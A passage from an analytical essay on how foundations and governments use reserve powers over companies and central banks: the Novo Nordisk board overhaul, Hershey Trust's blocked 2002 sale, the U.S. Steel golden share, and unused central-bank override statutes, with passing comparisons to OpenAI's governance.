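On 14 November shareholders elected Sørensen and three others with more than 90% of the vote, according to Reuters' *Novo Nordisk chair touts OTC future for Wegovy as top investor* (2025). That figure is a poor measure of outside investors' support because it includes the foundation's own votes. If every shareholder had voted, reaching 90% would have required about 56% of the votes outside the foundation's control. But if only 38% of those votes had been cast, the foundation could have reached 90% even with all of them against it. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, abstained. It gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Norway's sovereign wealth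 fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025).

Only two of the five shareholder-elected directors were then independent. At the annual meeting in March 2026, shareholders re-elected Sørensen and added three independent directors, so five of the eight were independent. Chopping (2026) reported in *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman* that the Norwegian fund again abstained in the vote on Sørensen, this time citing concerns about shareholder protection.

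The company's results have since been mixed. Calatayud, in *Novo Nordisk verkürzt Namen auf Novo*, reported in September 2026 that doctors had written more than five million prescriptions for a pill version of Wegovy since January, and that the company had raised its sales and profit forecasts. Disappointing trials of two newer drugs also worried investors. The new directors deserve little of the credit or blame, because Doustdar started three months before they did, the foundation said it supported his existing plans, and drugs take many years to develop.

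### What the earlier restraint had signalled

While Wegovy was making Novo Nordisk's shareholders rich, the foundation had little reason to replace anyone, so its inaction in those years was poor evidence about whether it would act in a crisis.

The directors may have drawn a different conclusion. Lund told the meeting that he and the foundation could not agree on either "governance principles" or the board's composition. After the foundation had kept its distance for years, an independent director could think it had a settled rule of choosing good people and letting them work. The foundation may have seen its distance as a habit that was convenient while the company did well. Its restraint had not committed it to either view, and the two could coexist until the company got into trouble.

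The foundation also exerted influence before it used its votes. Sørensen was attending board meetings months before October, and if Gronholt-Pedersen's account is right, his pressure affected when the company got a new chief executive. The board's offer of a partial renewal was probably also a concession to the foundation. The directors knew they would lose a vote, but most of them preferred to leave rather than accept the foundation's list. Directors who are sure to lose may still refuse to cooperate, particularly if they are experienced, have other work and want to protect a reputation for independence.

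Majken Schultz, who chairs the Carlsberg Foundation, said in an interview with Kongskov (2026), *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*, that she would never make Sørensen's move. The dispute had confirmed to her that her foundation should go in the opposite direction. But she also said that its board must understand the market and have advisers ready for a crisis, and that the company should know any "red lines" the foundation has.

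Schultz's approach could deter bad decisions better than silence does, because managers would know which decisions to avoid. Her statement may weaken the threat that she would take the company's chair herself, but it leaves open whether the Carlsberg Foundation would replace directors with other outsiders.

### Why the change lasted

OpenAI's directors also had the legal power to fire Sam Altman in 2023, but the company's staff and largest investor got the decision reversed within five days. The Novo Nordisk Foundation had several advantages over OpenAI's directors.

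The Novo Nordisk Foundation left the chief executive, Mike Doustdar, in place. Seven part-time directors lost their seats, but few of the company's roughly 78,000 employees had probably worked with any of them. Doustdar had no reason to organise resistance to an owner that had just endorsed him. The directors elected by employees stayed on the board.

The foundation could also put Sørensen in charge, and he already understood the company because he had run it for many years. Investors could check his explanation for the change against the company's sales, even if they disagreed with his remedy.

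Unlike Microsoft at OpenAI, the opponents could not take away anything the company urgently needed. Outside shareholders had put up most of the capital, but the company already had the money. Selling their shares would lower the price without changing any votes.

The foundation's task was also easier because it wanted the company to sell more medicine, as managers and investors did. A foundation that replaced a board to hold back a profitable product would be asking managers and investors to accept a loss. Novo Nordisk is therefore good evidence that a charitable owner can change a board and make the change last, but weaker evidence that it could make a company give up revenue.

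A foundation's board is supposed to judge the company's directors from outside, but Sørensen now leads both boards. If his plans for the company fail, the foundation's other board members will have to judge their own chair. Sørensen acknowledged the concern when he told Reuters that he wanted to make himself "redundant as quickly as possible" and that the foundation would then go back to keeping its distance.

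### Hershey's attempted sale in 2002

Milton Hershey founded both the chocolate company and a school for orphans in the Pennsylvania town named after him, and he gave most of his fortune to the school's trust. In 2002 the trust held about 31% of the company's shares and 77% of its votes, a split similar to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's. But no rule kept the trust from selling its shares. They made up just over half of its assets, so a long decline in the chocolate business could have hurt the school badly.

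In July 2002 the trustees announced a plan to sell their controlling stake and spread the money across other investments. Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on the news. Workers and residents of the town feared that a buyer would close factories and move the headquarters.

Mike Fisher, Pennsylvania's attorney general, was running for governor that year. He asked the Orphans' Court, which supervises trusts in the state, to stop the sale, arguing that it would harm the community. *Milton Hershey’s Trust*, a Philanthropy Roundtable account hostile to Fisher, says his argument that "the public is the ultimate beneficiary of all charitable trusts" was novel. Under that theory, trustees had to consider how a sale would affect people whom the trust's founding document did not name as beneficiaries. The account adds that Milton Hershey had considered selling the company more than once and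 had meant his wealth to serve the school's orphans first.

The court granted a preliminary injunction in September. Within weeks the trustees voted ten to seven to reject a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley, and gave up the sale. Most of the trustees who had supported the sale soon left the trust's board. The state's legislature then passed a law that requires such trustees to consider a company's importance to its community and to notify the attorney general before selling control.

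The trust had almost complete voting power over the company but still could not sell it. A sale requires a buyer and months of negotiation, so opponents had time to organise and find an official willing to go to court. Fisher could stop the sale without winning the case, because he only had to delay it until the trustees backed down.

### The event study

Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, used the announcement and the withdrawal to estimate what the trust's control cost shareholders. They ran an event study, a standard method for measuring how news affects a share price. The researcher estimates from earlier trading how a company's shares normally move with the market, then uses this to predict the price change on the days around the news. The difference between the actual and predicted changes is the "abnormal" return.

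Klick and Sitkoff found an abnormal gain of more than 25% when the trustees announced the sale in July and an abnormal loss of nearly 12% when they cancelled it in September. The opposite movements strengthen the result, because unrelated good news in July would not explain the later fall. They estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth. About $850 million of that loss fell on the trust, which held 31% of the shares, and the rest fell on the other shareholders. Capital Research Center later wrongly reported the whole $2.7 billion as a loss to the school's endowment.

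On this evidence, Klick and Sitkoff argue that Fisher hurt the children the trust was supposed to help, because the school missed a large gain and remained dependent on one company. They also conclude that the intervention made society as a whole worse off by keeping the company under an inferior owner.

The argument about the school is the stronger of the two, since a larger and more diversified endowment would have served it. The wider conclusion depends on where the $2.7 billion would have come from. A buyer may pay more for a company because it can run the business better, or because it expects to close a factory, pay workers less or charge more for chocolate after removing a competitor. In the second case, some of the shareholders' gain would have been a loss to employees, the town or customers, which a share price does not measure. The event study cannot distinguish these sources of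 profit.

It also does not measure whatever the town gained from keeping the headquarters and the jobs, which may have been worth much less than $2.7 billion. Fisher's candidacy is a reason to suspect he gave local voters more weight than distant shareholders, but his motives do not show how large the town's benefits were.

The same limit would apply to an AI developer. If the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee halted a release after OpenAI listed its shares, an event study could estimate what the delay cost investors. The harm the delay might have prevented would mostly have fallen on people outside the company and would not appear in the share price.

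### The replacement of directors in 2007

Five years later, the chocolate company had lost market share and its profits had fallen. In October 2007 the trust said publicly that it was dissatisfied with the results, and in November it used its votes to replace most of the company's directors. Kenneth Wolfe, a former chief executive of Hershey, returned as chairman.

The attorney general's office had gone to court over the sale but did not try to stop this change. The company stayed in the town under the same owner, so the community had much less to fear. The trust also needed neither a buyer nor anyone else's consent, so opponents had little time and few ways to act.

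Hershey, like Novo Nordisk, had already chosen a new chief executive, and the owner kept him. Both charities also brought back a former chief executive as chair. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a board is easier to replace when the owner keeps the chief executive whom the staff follow and has someone experienced ready to take over as chair.

The events of 2002 may have made the threat of replacing the board less credible before 2007. The company's directors had seen the trust announce a plan to sell the company, then retreat when it met resistance. But the failed sale was little evidence about whether the trust could replace them. Directors who assumed that it couldn't do that either would have underestimated it in 2007.

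### Who watches the charity

Since no shareholders can replace a foundation's board, public officials are supposed to supervise it, and Denmark and the American states do so differently.

In Denmark, the Danish Business Authority supervises foundations that own businesses under a 2014 law. A foundation needs its approval to change its articles, and the authority can remove board members who seriously neglect their duties. These powers protect the structure well. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's board could not decide on its own to sell the A shares, even if investors made a good offer. But the authority only checks whether a foundation obeys the law and its articles. It leaves business judgment to the board, including whether Lund or Sørensen had the better plan for selling Wegovy. The authority also protects the foundation's purposes rather than the company's other shareholders, who must rely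 on company law.

An American state attorney general has broader discretion. The office can investigate a charity, negotiate with it or sue it, and a court may then stop a particular decision, as one did in 2002. Attorneys general can also negotiate conditions in advance, as those of Delaware and California did for OpenAI's restructuring. In most states they are elected, so they have more reason to act when a factory is threatened than to spend years on a charity's costly mistakes that attract little public attention. Klick and Sitkoff present the Hershey affair as an example of how badly this supervision can work.

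If an attorney general does too little, others can rarely step in. The Hershey school's alumni association went to court after the attorney general's office relaxed reforms it had earlier obtained from the trust. In 2006 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the association had no right to sue. The court, as quoted by Capital Research Center, called the graduates' concern "real and commendable" but said the trust had not provided for a "shadow board" to challenge its decisions.

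## A government's special share: U.S. Steel

A golden share is a single share with little or no economic value that lets its holder, normally a government, veto listed acts such as a takeover or a factory closure. The holder can block these acts by refusing permission, whereas an attorney general who objects to what a charity does with its company usually has to persuade a judge. The US government obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025 as a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy it. Three months later, U.S. Steel announced that it would stop work at a plant in Illinois, then dropped the plan after a warning from the government.

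### Golden shares in Europe

The British government introduced golden shares in the 1980s to block unwelcome buyers of the state-owned companies it was privatising. It still has one in the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, and Brazil has one in the aircraft maker Embraer, according to The Deep Dive's *Trump Admin OKs US Steel Buyout With "Golden Share"*. Other European governments followed, but from 2002 the EU's Court of Justice struck down several of these powers, including France's over the oil company Elf-Aquitaine and Britain's over the airport operator BAA. The court held that they discouraged investors from other member states and so restricted the free movement of capital. A government could justify such a restriction, for example to secure energy supplies, but only if it went no further than necessary and investors could know in advance when the government would object. France's rules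 failed because they set no precise criteria for the minister's decision. Belgium's golden shares in two energy companies survived because the minister could object only to certain decisions, had to meet a deadline, and had to give reasons that could be challenged in court.

### What Nippon Steel agreed to

President Joe Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025 on national security grounds. Donald Trump had also campaigned against the deal, but as president he ordered a new review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign takeovers. He approved the purchase on 13 June, and the companies completed it five days later for about $14 billion. Nippon Steel signed a national security agreement and promised to invest about $11 billion in U.S. Steel by 2028. The deal appears to be the first in which CFIUS has required a buyer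 to grant a perpetual golden share, according to Cooley, Carone and Liu's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*.

U.S. Steel needs written consent to close or idle plants, move production or jobs abroad, change its name, move its headquarters or reduce the promised investment. It also needs consent to buy competing American businesses and to make certain decisions about trade, labour and foreign supplies, according to Spotlight PA's *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have* (2025). This works as a right of prior approval, though officials call it a veto.

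Consent must come from Trump or someone he designates while he is president, and from the Treasury and Commerce departments under any other president. The White House said the share belonged "to whoever the president is", but the charter names Trump. Stephen Heifetz, a former CFIUS official, told S&P Global (2025) that this might make little difference, because the departments report to the president anyway. The charter also bars anyone connected with the investment firm Ancora from acting as Trump's designee. Ancora had tried to replace U.S. Steel's chief executive, David Burritt, so the clause keeps Burritt's opponents from using the government's power against him.

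The share has no expiry date, but its ban on closing, idling or selling plants lasts only until 18 June 2027 for the Granite City plant in Illinois and until 18 June 2035 for the other plants. The ban allows temporary idling at all of them.

The government can also appoint one director. Like Anthropic's Class T shares, the golden share gives its holder a say in who sits on the board but no economic rights. One director cannot outvote the others, so the seat is more useful as a source of information than as a vote.

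### The plan for Granite City

U.S. Steel had idled the last working blast furnace at Granite City in 2023, but the plant continued to process steel slabs into sheet for cars, pipes and construction. On 5 September 2025 the company said it would stop sending slabs there at the end of October, according to the United Steelworkers union's letter *Not So Fast* (2025). It wanted to concentrate the work at plants in Pennsylvania and Indiana. Newsday reported that the company promised not to lay off any of the roughly 800 workers or cut their pay, and said they would keep the plant ready to operate.

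The managers may have thought a plant with a full staff and working equipment did not count as closed or idled, or that the exception for temporary idling covered it. U.S. Steel later said it was complying fully with the agreement. The union accused the company of trying to "wiggle out" of its commitments.

On 11 September Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that a plan to close one of the company's plants was "nonsense" and that Trump had "enforced" the golden share. *Did President Trump Intervene to Keep Granite City Works Open?* (2025), a local blog post, pointed out that Lutnick did not name the plant. On 19 September The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by Fortune (2025), reported that Lutnick had telephoned Burritt, said he would not allow work to stop, and warned that Trump would use the share. U.S. Steel announced the same day that it would keep supplying Granite City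 "indefinitely". It said it had "found a solution" but did not explain it.

### Whether Trump used the power

Accounts differ on whether Trump invoked the golden share or only threatened to. In *Trump officials blocked US Steel from stopping work at plant*, Lutnick is reported to have told Burritt on the call that Trump "was invoking" it. WTTW's *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel's Decision to Stop Processing* (2025) reports that the White House said on 22 September it had blocked the decision "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". *Tools of Statecraft* (2026), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, describes the government as "exercising its right to veto".

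Burritt later denied that there had been a veto (CBS News, *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*). In June 2026 a reporter asked Lutnick whether the government had exercised the share or influenced the company indirectly. He answered "a little bit" and indicated that the government had not needed to use the share because everyone had largely agreed (CBS News, *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*).

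Trump therefore probably did not formally refuse consent. The White House claimed only a threat, though it had every reason to claim a veto if there had been one. There is also no public sign that U.S. Steel ever asked for written consent, so Trump may have had no request to refuse.

By the government's account, Granite City is a documented case of an anticipated reaction. But the managers announced their plan and changed it after Lutnick told them what Trump would do, whereas Friedrich's diplomats usually foresaw objections by themselves.

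### Other explanations for the reversal

The union told its members that it had beaten back the plan. Nikki Budzinski, a Democratic member of Congress from Illinois, also claimed credit, writing that U.S. Steel had reversed its decision "after we put the pressure on", Transport Topics reported. The company had just promised to protect its workers' jobs, so it had reason to avoid a public quarrel with them. But some of the pressure was on Trump, whom Budzinski had accused of "turning his back" on the plant's workers, according to Manufacturing Dive. The campaign may have persuaded him to threaten the company, and the threat may then have led it to reverse its decision. In that case, the union and the golden share both contributed.

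U.S. Steel explained that it had always wanted "to maintain flexibility". Burritt has since said that the company restarted a blast furnace at Granite City because demand had risen. Rising demand would be a good reason to keep the plant working, but the company did not mention it in September, and only two weeks earlier it had decided that it could do without the plant. The company's costs better explain why it gave way so easily. It was going to pay the workers and maintain the equipment anyway, so the plan would have saved relatively little, and even a modest threat could have deterred it.

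The government's general influence over the steel industry is harder to rule out as an explanation. Burritt has called Trump's tariffs on imported steel a "game changer", and Lutnick's department enforces them. A chief executive in Burritt's position might have listened to Lutnick even without the golden share.

The evidence that the threat was the main cause is its timing and what officials said, but those officials wanted credit for saving the plant, and U.S. Steel declined to discuss their claim. The threat probably mattered, but nobody has published the company's internal discussions, which could show how much.

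### After Granite City

The government's seat was still empty when Nippon Steel named the rest of U.S. Steel's new board, according to TribLive's *Nippon rounds out U.S. Steel board with 'world-class' American businessmen*. Trump filled it on 20 November 2025 in a *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), appointing David Shapiro, a lawyer at the Commerce Department. He also designated William Kimmitt, an under secretary there, to exercise the consent rights. Trump was formally using the share's appointment power, not its consent rights. U.S. Steel had said the seat was for an independent director. Shapiro is independent of the company but works for the government, and unless Trump decides otherwise, he keeps the seat only while he remains a government employee.

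Burritt said in April 2026 that the share had not altered the company's strategy, according to Semafor's *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026). Lutnick, however, said in June that the company had to weigh the share whenever it considered a move that "makes another dollar", and that officials talked to it about finding ways to grow instead of cutting. He called the approach "noses in, fingers out". Neither is a neutral witness, since Burritt wants to seem in charge of his company and Lutnick wants credit for protecting jobs. Such conversations also leave little public evidence. But since September 2025 the managers have known that the government will object to a cut even when nobody loses a job, and they have good reason to raise such plans with Lutnick before announcing them.

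The union's contract with U.S. Steel expired on 1 September 2026. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, said that the share gave the union leverage over matters that are normally hard to bargain about, because it already restricted moving jobs overseas. That restriction did not cover the union's main fear, that Nippon Steel would move work to non-union plants within the United States. The share's restrictions could also make the company more reluctant to raise wages, since cutting costs elsewhere would be harder if business got worse. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026) reports these arguments.

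U.S. Steel and the United Steelworkers extended the old contract while they negotiated, then reached a tentative agreement that includes $4.5 billion of investment at unionised plants. The union said this gave workers more security than the national security agreement alone, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026). The government is not publicly known to have threatened to use its share during the talks.

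### Why the threat was believable

The agreement specifically required consent to idle the Granite City plant, so Burritt could dispute whether stopping the supply of slabs amounted to idling it, but not whether idling it needed consent. OpenAI's managers have more room to argue, because its safety committee's powers cover "safety and security" in general.

The government also had time to act, because U.S. Steel gave almost eight weeks' notice. The company could hardly have stopped production in secret with 800 union members at the plant. Lutnick only had to make a phone call, and the government had no money invested in U.S. Steel to lose.

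Burritt had little prospect of reversing a refusal. He lacked the staff support that OpenAI's chief executive had against the board, because the workers at Granite City wanted what the government wanted. He also could not expect much help from judges. *Tools of Statecraft* explains that courts cannot review a president's finding that a foreign takeover threatens national security, and have little room to reject the terms of an agreement based on such a finding.

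Trump's order approving the takeover gave him further leverage. The White House order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel*, prohibits the purchase unless the companies sign the agreement and keep complying with it, so a serious breach could put the whole purchase in question. Sarah Bauerle Danzman, cited in *Tools of Statecraft*, argues that the government's enforcement options are relatively weak, and undoing a completed $14 billion takeover would be difficult. But Burritt would have been risking a dispute over the entire takeover to save some money at one plant.

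A sharp fall in demand would be a harder test. Keeping an unprofitable plant open for years would cost far more than supplying Granite City with slabs. Managers might then ask for consent to close it and publicise the losses if Trump refused. Burritt has said the company would need approval to close a plant, but also that "we can't guarantee things are going to stay open".

### National security or politics

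The golden share's stated purpose is to protect national security, and keeping steel production in the United States plausibly serves that purpose. Keeping a plant open also wins votes. Velazquez said the share would give workers significant leverage under a consistently pro-union president, but called it "a wild card" under one who does not define himself by support for unions. Noah (2026), in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections*, argued that the share had put Trump in a bind. A president who can forbid a closure is likely to be blamed for permitting one, so he may refuse consent before an election even if the closure would not harm national security.

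*Tools of Statecraft* defends the arrangement. Nippon Steel accepted it voluntarily, and many of its terms resemble those of earlier CFIUS agreements. A fixed ban on closures would apply whatever happened to the steel market, whereas a company that needs consent can try to persuade the government that a closure is justified. That flexibility is useful, but it also lets the president decide for political reasons. The charter lists the acts that need consent but requires only that Trump or his designee give it in writing. Belgium's minister, by contrast, had to explain his objections and might have to defend them in court. Trump could refuse consent because of national security or because of an election in Pennsylvania, and U.S. Steel would have little chance of proving which.

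## Government overrides of central banks that have never been used

The governments of Australia, Canada and Britain can order their central banks to adopt a different policy, but they must do it in public, whereas Donald Trump can refuse U.S. Steel's requests without giving a reason. None of the three governments has ever used this power. When Australian politicians argued in 2023 and 2024 about whether to repeal their government's power, they had to explain what they thought an unused power was for.

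Governments usually leave interest rates to the central bank because a minister facing an election may want low rates now, even if they cause inflation later.

### The three statutes

Section 11 of the *Reserve Bank Act 1959* (Federal Register of Legislation, 1959) applies when the government and one of the boards of the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) disagree about whether a policy is "directed to the greatest advantage of the people of Australia". The Treasurer, Australia's finance minister, and the board must first try to agree. If they fail, the board gives the Treasurer a written statement of its position. The Governor-General, acting on ministers' advice, can then set the bank's policy by order. The Treasurer must tell the board that the government accepts responsibility for that policy.

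Section 14 of the Bank of Canada Act requires the finance minister and the governor of the Bank of Canada to consult regularly. If they still disagree, the minister can give the governor a written directive, which the bank must follow. The directive must be specific and state how long it applies.

Section 19 of the *Bank of England Act 1998* sets a stricter test. The Treasury can give the bank directions only if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" both require them. While the order giving the directions is in force, it suspends the bank's statutory objectives, which are to maintain stable prices and, subject to that, to support the government's economic policy.

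| | Australia, section 11 | Canada, section 14 | Britain, section 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A disagreement that talks have not settled | A disagreement that consultation has not settled | The public interest and extreme economic circumstances |
| Who decides | The Governor-General, on ministers' advice | The finance minister, with the cabinet's approval | The Treasury, after consulting the bank's governor |
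| What Parliament receives | The order and statements from the government and the board, within 15 sitting days | The directive, within 15 days if Parliament is sitting; the official gazette publishes it at once | The order, which both Houses must approve within 28 days |
| When it lapses | No fixed limit | At the end of the period it states | After 28 days without approval, and after three months in any case |

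The Australian power has the broadest trigger and no expiry date, but it is the only one that requires the government to publish the bank's objections. The government has 15 sitting days to do so, which can take two or three months. The British Treasury could make a second order when the first expired, because section 19 does not forbid it, but Parliament would have to approve that order too.

### The Coyne affair

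Canada adopted its directive power after a government with no legal way to overrule the central bank tried to remove the governor instead.

In the late 1950s James Coyne, governor of the Bank of Canada, kept credit tight to hold down inflation while unemployment rose. Donald Fleming, who became finance minister in 1957, told Parliament that monetary policy was the bank's responsibility, not the government's, which spared him the blame for high interest rates. Coyne also gave speeches criticising Canada's dependence on foreign capital, and many heard them as attacks on the government's economic policy.

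On 30 May 1961 Fleming asked Coyne to resign, seven months before Coyne's term ended. The two disagreed over policy, and Fleming also objected to a pension of $25,000 a year that the bank's directors had approved for Coyne. Coyne refused and took the dispute to the press. The government then introduced a bill declaring his office vacant. The House of Commons, where the government had a large majority, passed it without letting Coyne testify. The Senate, where the opposition had a majority, heard him and rejected the bill. Coyne treated the vote as a vindication and resigned the same day, 13 July.

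His successor, Louis Rasminsky, agreed with the government on two principles that summer. The bank would ordinarily be responsible for monetary policy, but if the government disapproved of the policy, it had the right and the responsibility to direct the bank to change it. Parliament wrote the directive power into law in 1967.

This arrangement became known as dual responsibility. A finance minister who can issue a directive but does not has accepted the bank's policy, so he can no longer say, as Fleming did, that high interest rates have nothing to do with him. A governor who received a directive would be under strong pressure to resign, because he would otherwise have to carry out a policy he had just told the minister was wrong.

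The governor would probably resign if given a directive, which discourages the minister from issuing one and losing a governor in the middle of an economic dispute. The governor also has to show restraint, because he cannot ignore the government indefinitely without risking his job. Both therefore have reason to settle their differences early and in private.

A minister can also wait for the governor's term to end. John Crow, a governor known for his strict opposition to inflation, left in 1994 after he and a new government failed to agree on conditions for his reappointment. The government appointed his deputy and kept the existing target range for inflation. It changed the governor without having to issue a directive or defend one in Parliament.

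### Australia's argument over repeal

Australia's override also originated in a dispute that a government lost. In the Depression of the early 1930s the Treasurer, Ted Theodore, wanted to spend more, but the Commonwealth Bank, then the country's central bank, refused to lend him the money, and the government had no legal power to compel it. Ben Chifley's Labor government created the override in 1945, and Robert Menzies, from the other side of politics, kept it when he set up the RBA in 1959, according to *Section 11 keeps the Reserve Bank's economic wizardry in check*, an article by the pensioners' association CPSA. An official inquiry into the financial system also supported the power in 1981. It warned that full independence for the bank would substitute "bureaucratic for political discretion", in a passage circulated by the Citizens Party, a small party that campaigned to keep section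 11.

In 2023 three independent reviewers of the RBA recommended repealing the override. One of them, Carolyn Wilkins, had been second-in-command at the Bank of Canada, where she worked under a similar power. According to The Nightly's *Greens and Labor seal 11-hour deal to shake up central bank structure*, the review argued that keeping the override would undermine the RBA's credibility. On this argument, an override can do harm without being used. If businesses and unions think a minister might force interest rates down, they will expect higher inflation and set prices and wages accordingly. The RBA would then need higher rates to keep inflation at the same level.

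Another reviewer, Gordon de Brouwer, defended the recommendation before a Senate committee in February 2024. According to Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill*, a chapter of the committee's report, he argued that no government had used section 11, that similar countries had no such power, and that the section gave the final decision to ministers rather than to Parliament, which could always pass a law if it disagreed with the bank. He also thought it unhealthy to set up every dispute as a confrontation between ministers and the bank.

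Lack of use is a poor argument for repeal, because a power that works by threat may never need to be used. The international comparison is also selective. Luke Yeaman, a senior Treasury official, told the committee that Japan, New Zealand, Sweden, the United States and the European Union had no such override, but Canada and Britain do, and their systems of government are among the closest to Australia's. De Brouwer's point about Parliament is stronger, since section 11 requires ministers only to inform Parliament after they have acted. But that point could justify a rule like Britain's, under which an order lapses unless both Houses approve it, as well as it justifies repeal.

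Opponents of repeal included Peter Costello, Treasurer from 1996 to 2007, and Ian Macfarlane, the RBA's governor for most of that time. Costello told the committee that the central question was whether Parliament should keep its sovereignty over monetary policy. Macfarlane thought governments would use such a politically demanding procedure only in extreme cases, but he warned that in a crisis without section 11 they would resort to "hastily put together legislation".

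The Coyne affair supports Macfarlane, because Canada's government had no override and instead hurried out a bill to remove Coyne as governor. It also supports the reviewers, because the Senate stopped that bill. Australian governments seldom control their Senate either, so repealing the override would have made it much harder to overrule the bank, even in a real emergency.

Economists at the Australia Institute, a left-leaning think tank, defended section 11. Matt Grudnoff told the committee that an elected government should prevail over an unelected board in a serious dispute, and that a bank could be independent even if the government could overrule it. In his written submission, *RBA Reform Bill* (Grudnoff, 2024), he called the plan to repeal the power an error. His colleague Richard Denniss argued that repeal might make the RBA less independent, because ministers who lacked an open procedure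 would put private pressure on board members. Yeaman rejected this, arguing that Parliament could still legislate. Michele Bullock, the RBA's governor, took no side and said the decision was for the government and Parliament.

### What the 2024 reform enacted

The Labor government's bill would have repealed the power, but it needed votes from other parties in the Senate, and both the conservative Coalition and the Greens opposed repeal. The Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, then offered the Coalition a version that kept the power but would "limit it to emergency circumstances and not just differences of opinion", according to AAP's *Door opens for long-delayed Reserve Bank reforms*.

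Labor reached a deal with the Greens instead. InDaily's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* (2024) reports that the Greens had earlier wanted the government to use the override to cut interest rates, but Labor refused. The law does not limit the surviving power to emergencies, although InDaily calls it an emergency power.

The *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) repealed only the first subsection of section 11, which required the bank's boards to keep the government informed, and put a similar duty in a new section. It left the override unchanged. The steps for resolving a dispute in the law that took effect in March 2025 match the earlier version word for word (AustLII, *Differences of opinion with Government on questions of policy*).

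The reform also gave monetary policy to a specialised board and declared that its members are "not subject to direction from anyone (including direction from the Government)". But that independence is subject to the rest of the Act, including section 11. Ministers may not tell a board member how to vote, but they can still overrule the board's decision by following the public procedure.

### What publicity costs and what it achieves

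A Treasurer who overruled the RBA would have to publish the board's objections alongside his own reasons and accept responsibility for the result. If inflation then rose, the opposition could quote the board's warning. Investors might also respond to a forced interest rate cut by demanding higher interest on long-term loans. That would partly reverse the cut's effect, and the government could not prevent it by law.

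These drawbacks make the power useless in minor disputes, but it may be effective in large ones. Suppose a government would rather accept interest rates up to two percentage points above its preferred level than use the override. The central bank could ignore the threat if it wanted rates one point higher, but if it wanted them three points higher, it would have reason to stop just short of two. Decades of ordinary disagreements would then pass without an order, even though the power limited how far the bank would go.

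Publicity also complicates Denniss's argument by making private pressure more attractive, since a minister can telephone the governor without publishing anything. The procedure helps a governor who is willing to resist, because he can tell the minister to issue an order or leave the decision alone. It gives less protection when the governor is happy to comply quietly.

All three countries have regular channels for consultation, so an override should seldom come as a surprise. The head of Australia's Treasury sits on the RBA's monetary policy board, though in a personal capacity, and must keep in close contact with the governor. In Britain, a Treasury observer may speak but not vote at meetings of the committee that sets interest rates, according to the Bank of England. Governments can use these contacts to object before a decision, but there is little public evidence of whether the bank then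 changed its mind because of the override power, because of a good argument, or not at all.

The power assigns responsibility only if voters know that it exists. In October 2022, as British mortgage costs rose, Tax Research UK's *The government can set interest rates* (2022) complained that ministers including Thérèse Coffey were saying the coming crisis was not their fault because the Bank of England set interest rates. The post argued that section 19 made this untrue, because millions of unaffordable mortgages would surely count as extreme circumstances. But the phrase is vague enough for ministers to disagree, and observers could not infer much about the Treasury's willingness to use the power from the fact that it hadn't.

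Australia's trigger is broader because any disagreement between the government and the RBA can start the procedure. In November 2026 campaigners who feared a recession urged Anthony Albanese's government to overturn the RBA's latest rate rise, according to The Point's *Recession fears spark calls for Albanese to overturn RBA rate rise*. The Point belongs to the Australia Institute, which started a petition calling for the rise to be overturned. The government cannot reply that conditions are not extreme enough. It can say that it agrees with the rise or that it would rather leave the decision to the bank, but by the logic of dual responsibility it is answerable for the result either way. Many borrowers may still blame only the bank, however, because The Point describes the power as "little-known".

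### Evidence on banks' behaviour and inflation

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti's 1992 index of central banks' legal independence includes a question about who has the final word when the bank and the government disagree. Higher overall scores tended to go with lower inflation among rich countries, but not among poorer ones. This is weak evidence about overrides, because the question about the final word is only one of 16 items. Voters who dislike inflation may also demand an independent bank and tolerate high interest rates, in which case their views partly explain both the law and the low inflation.

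Each country's history separates the override from other changes a little better. From 1946 the British Treasury could give the Bank of England directions in the public interest. It never formally used this power, but the government decided interest rates until 1997. In 1998 Parliament removed monetary policy from the general power and created a narrower one in section 19. Since then the Bank has set interest rates, and the Treasury has not used section 19 either. Unused overrides have therefore existed alongside both almost complete political control and a large degree of independence.

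Australia's section 11 override was in force both when inflation passed 17% in 1975 and when it stayed mostly between 2% and 3% after the early 1990s. The RBA became independent in practice during the 1990s, without any change to the override. Canada has had its directive power since 1967, but inflation became low and steady only after the government and the bank began setting a joint target in 1991. The Fraser Institute's *The Ebb and Flow of Bank of Canada Independence* concludes that measures based on central-bank law alone cannot capture the relationship between the government and the bank, because agreements, personal dealings and individual values have been vital to it.

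All three banks achieved long periods of low inflation while subject to an override, which is evidence against the reviewers' fear that an override must ruin a bank's credibility. This does not rule out a small loss of credibility. Investors might have accepted slightly lower interest rates from Australia if section 11 had not existed, and we could not detect that effect by comparing decades as different as the 1970s and the 2000s.

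India provides more direct evidence that a threatened override can affect a central bank. Its government may direct the Reserve Bank of India in the public interest after consulting the governor. No government had used this power when newspapers reported in October 2018 that the finance ministry had begun consultations under it. The government and the Reserve Bank disagreed about restrictions on weak banks and about how much capital the Reserve Bank should keep. In November the Reserve Bank's board agreed to create a committee on its capital and gave commercial banks an extra year to meet a capital requirement. The government had still issued no direction when the governor, Urjit Patel, resigned in December, citing personal reasons.

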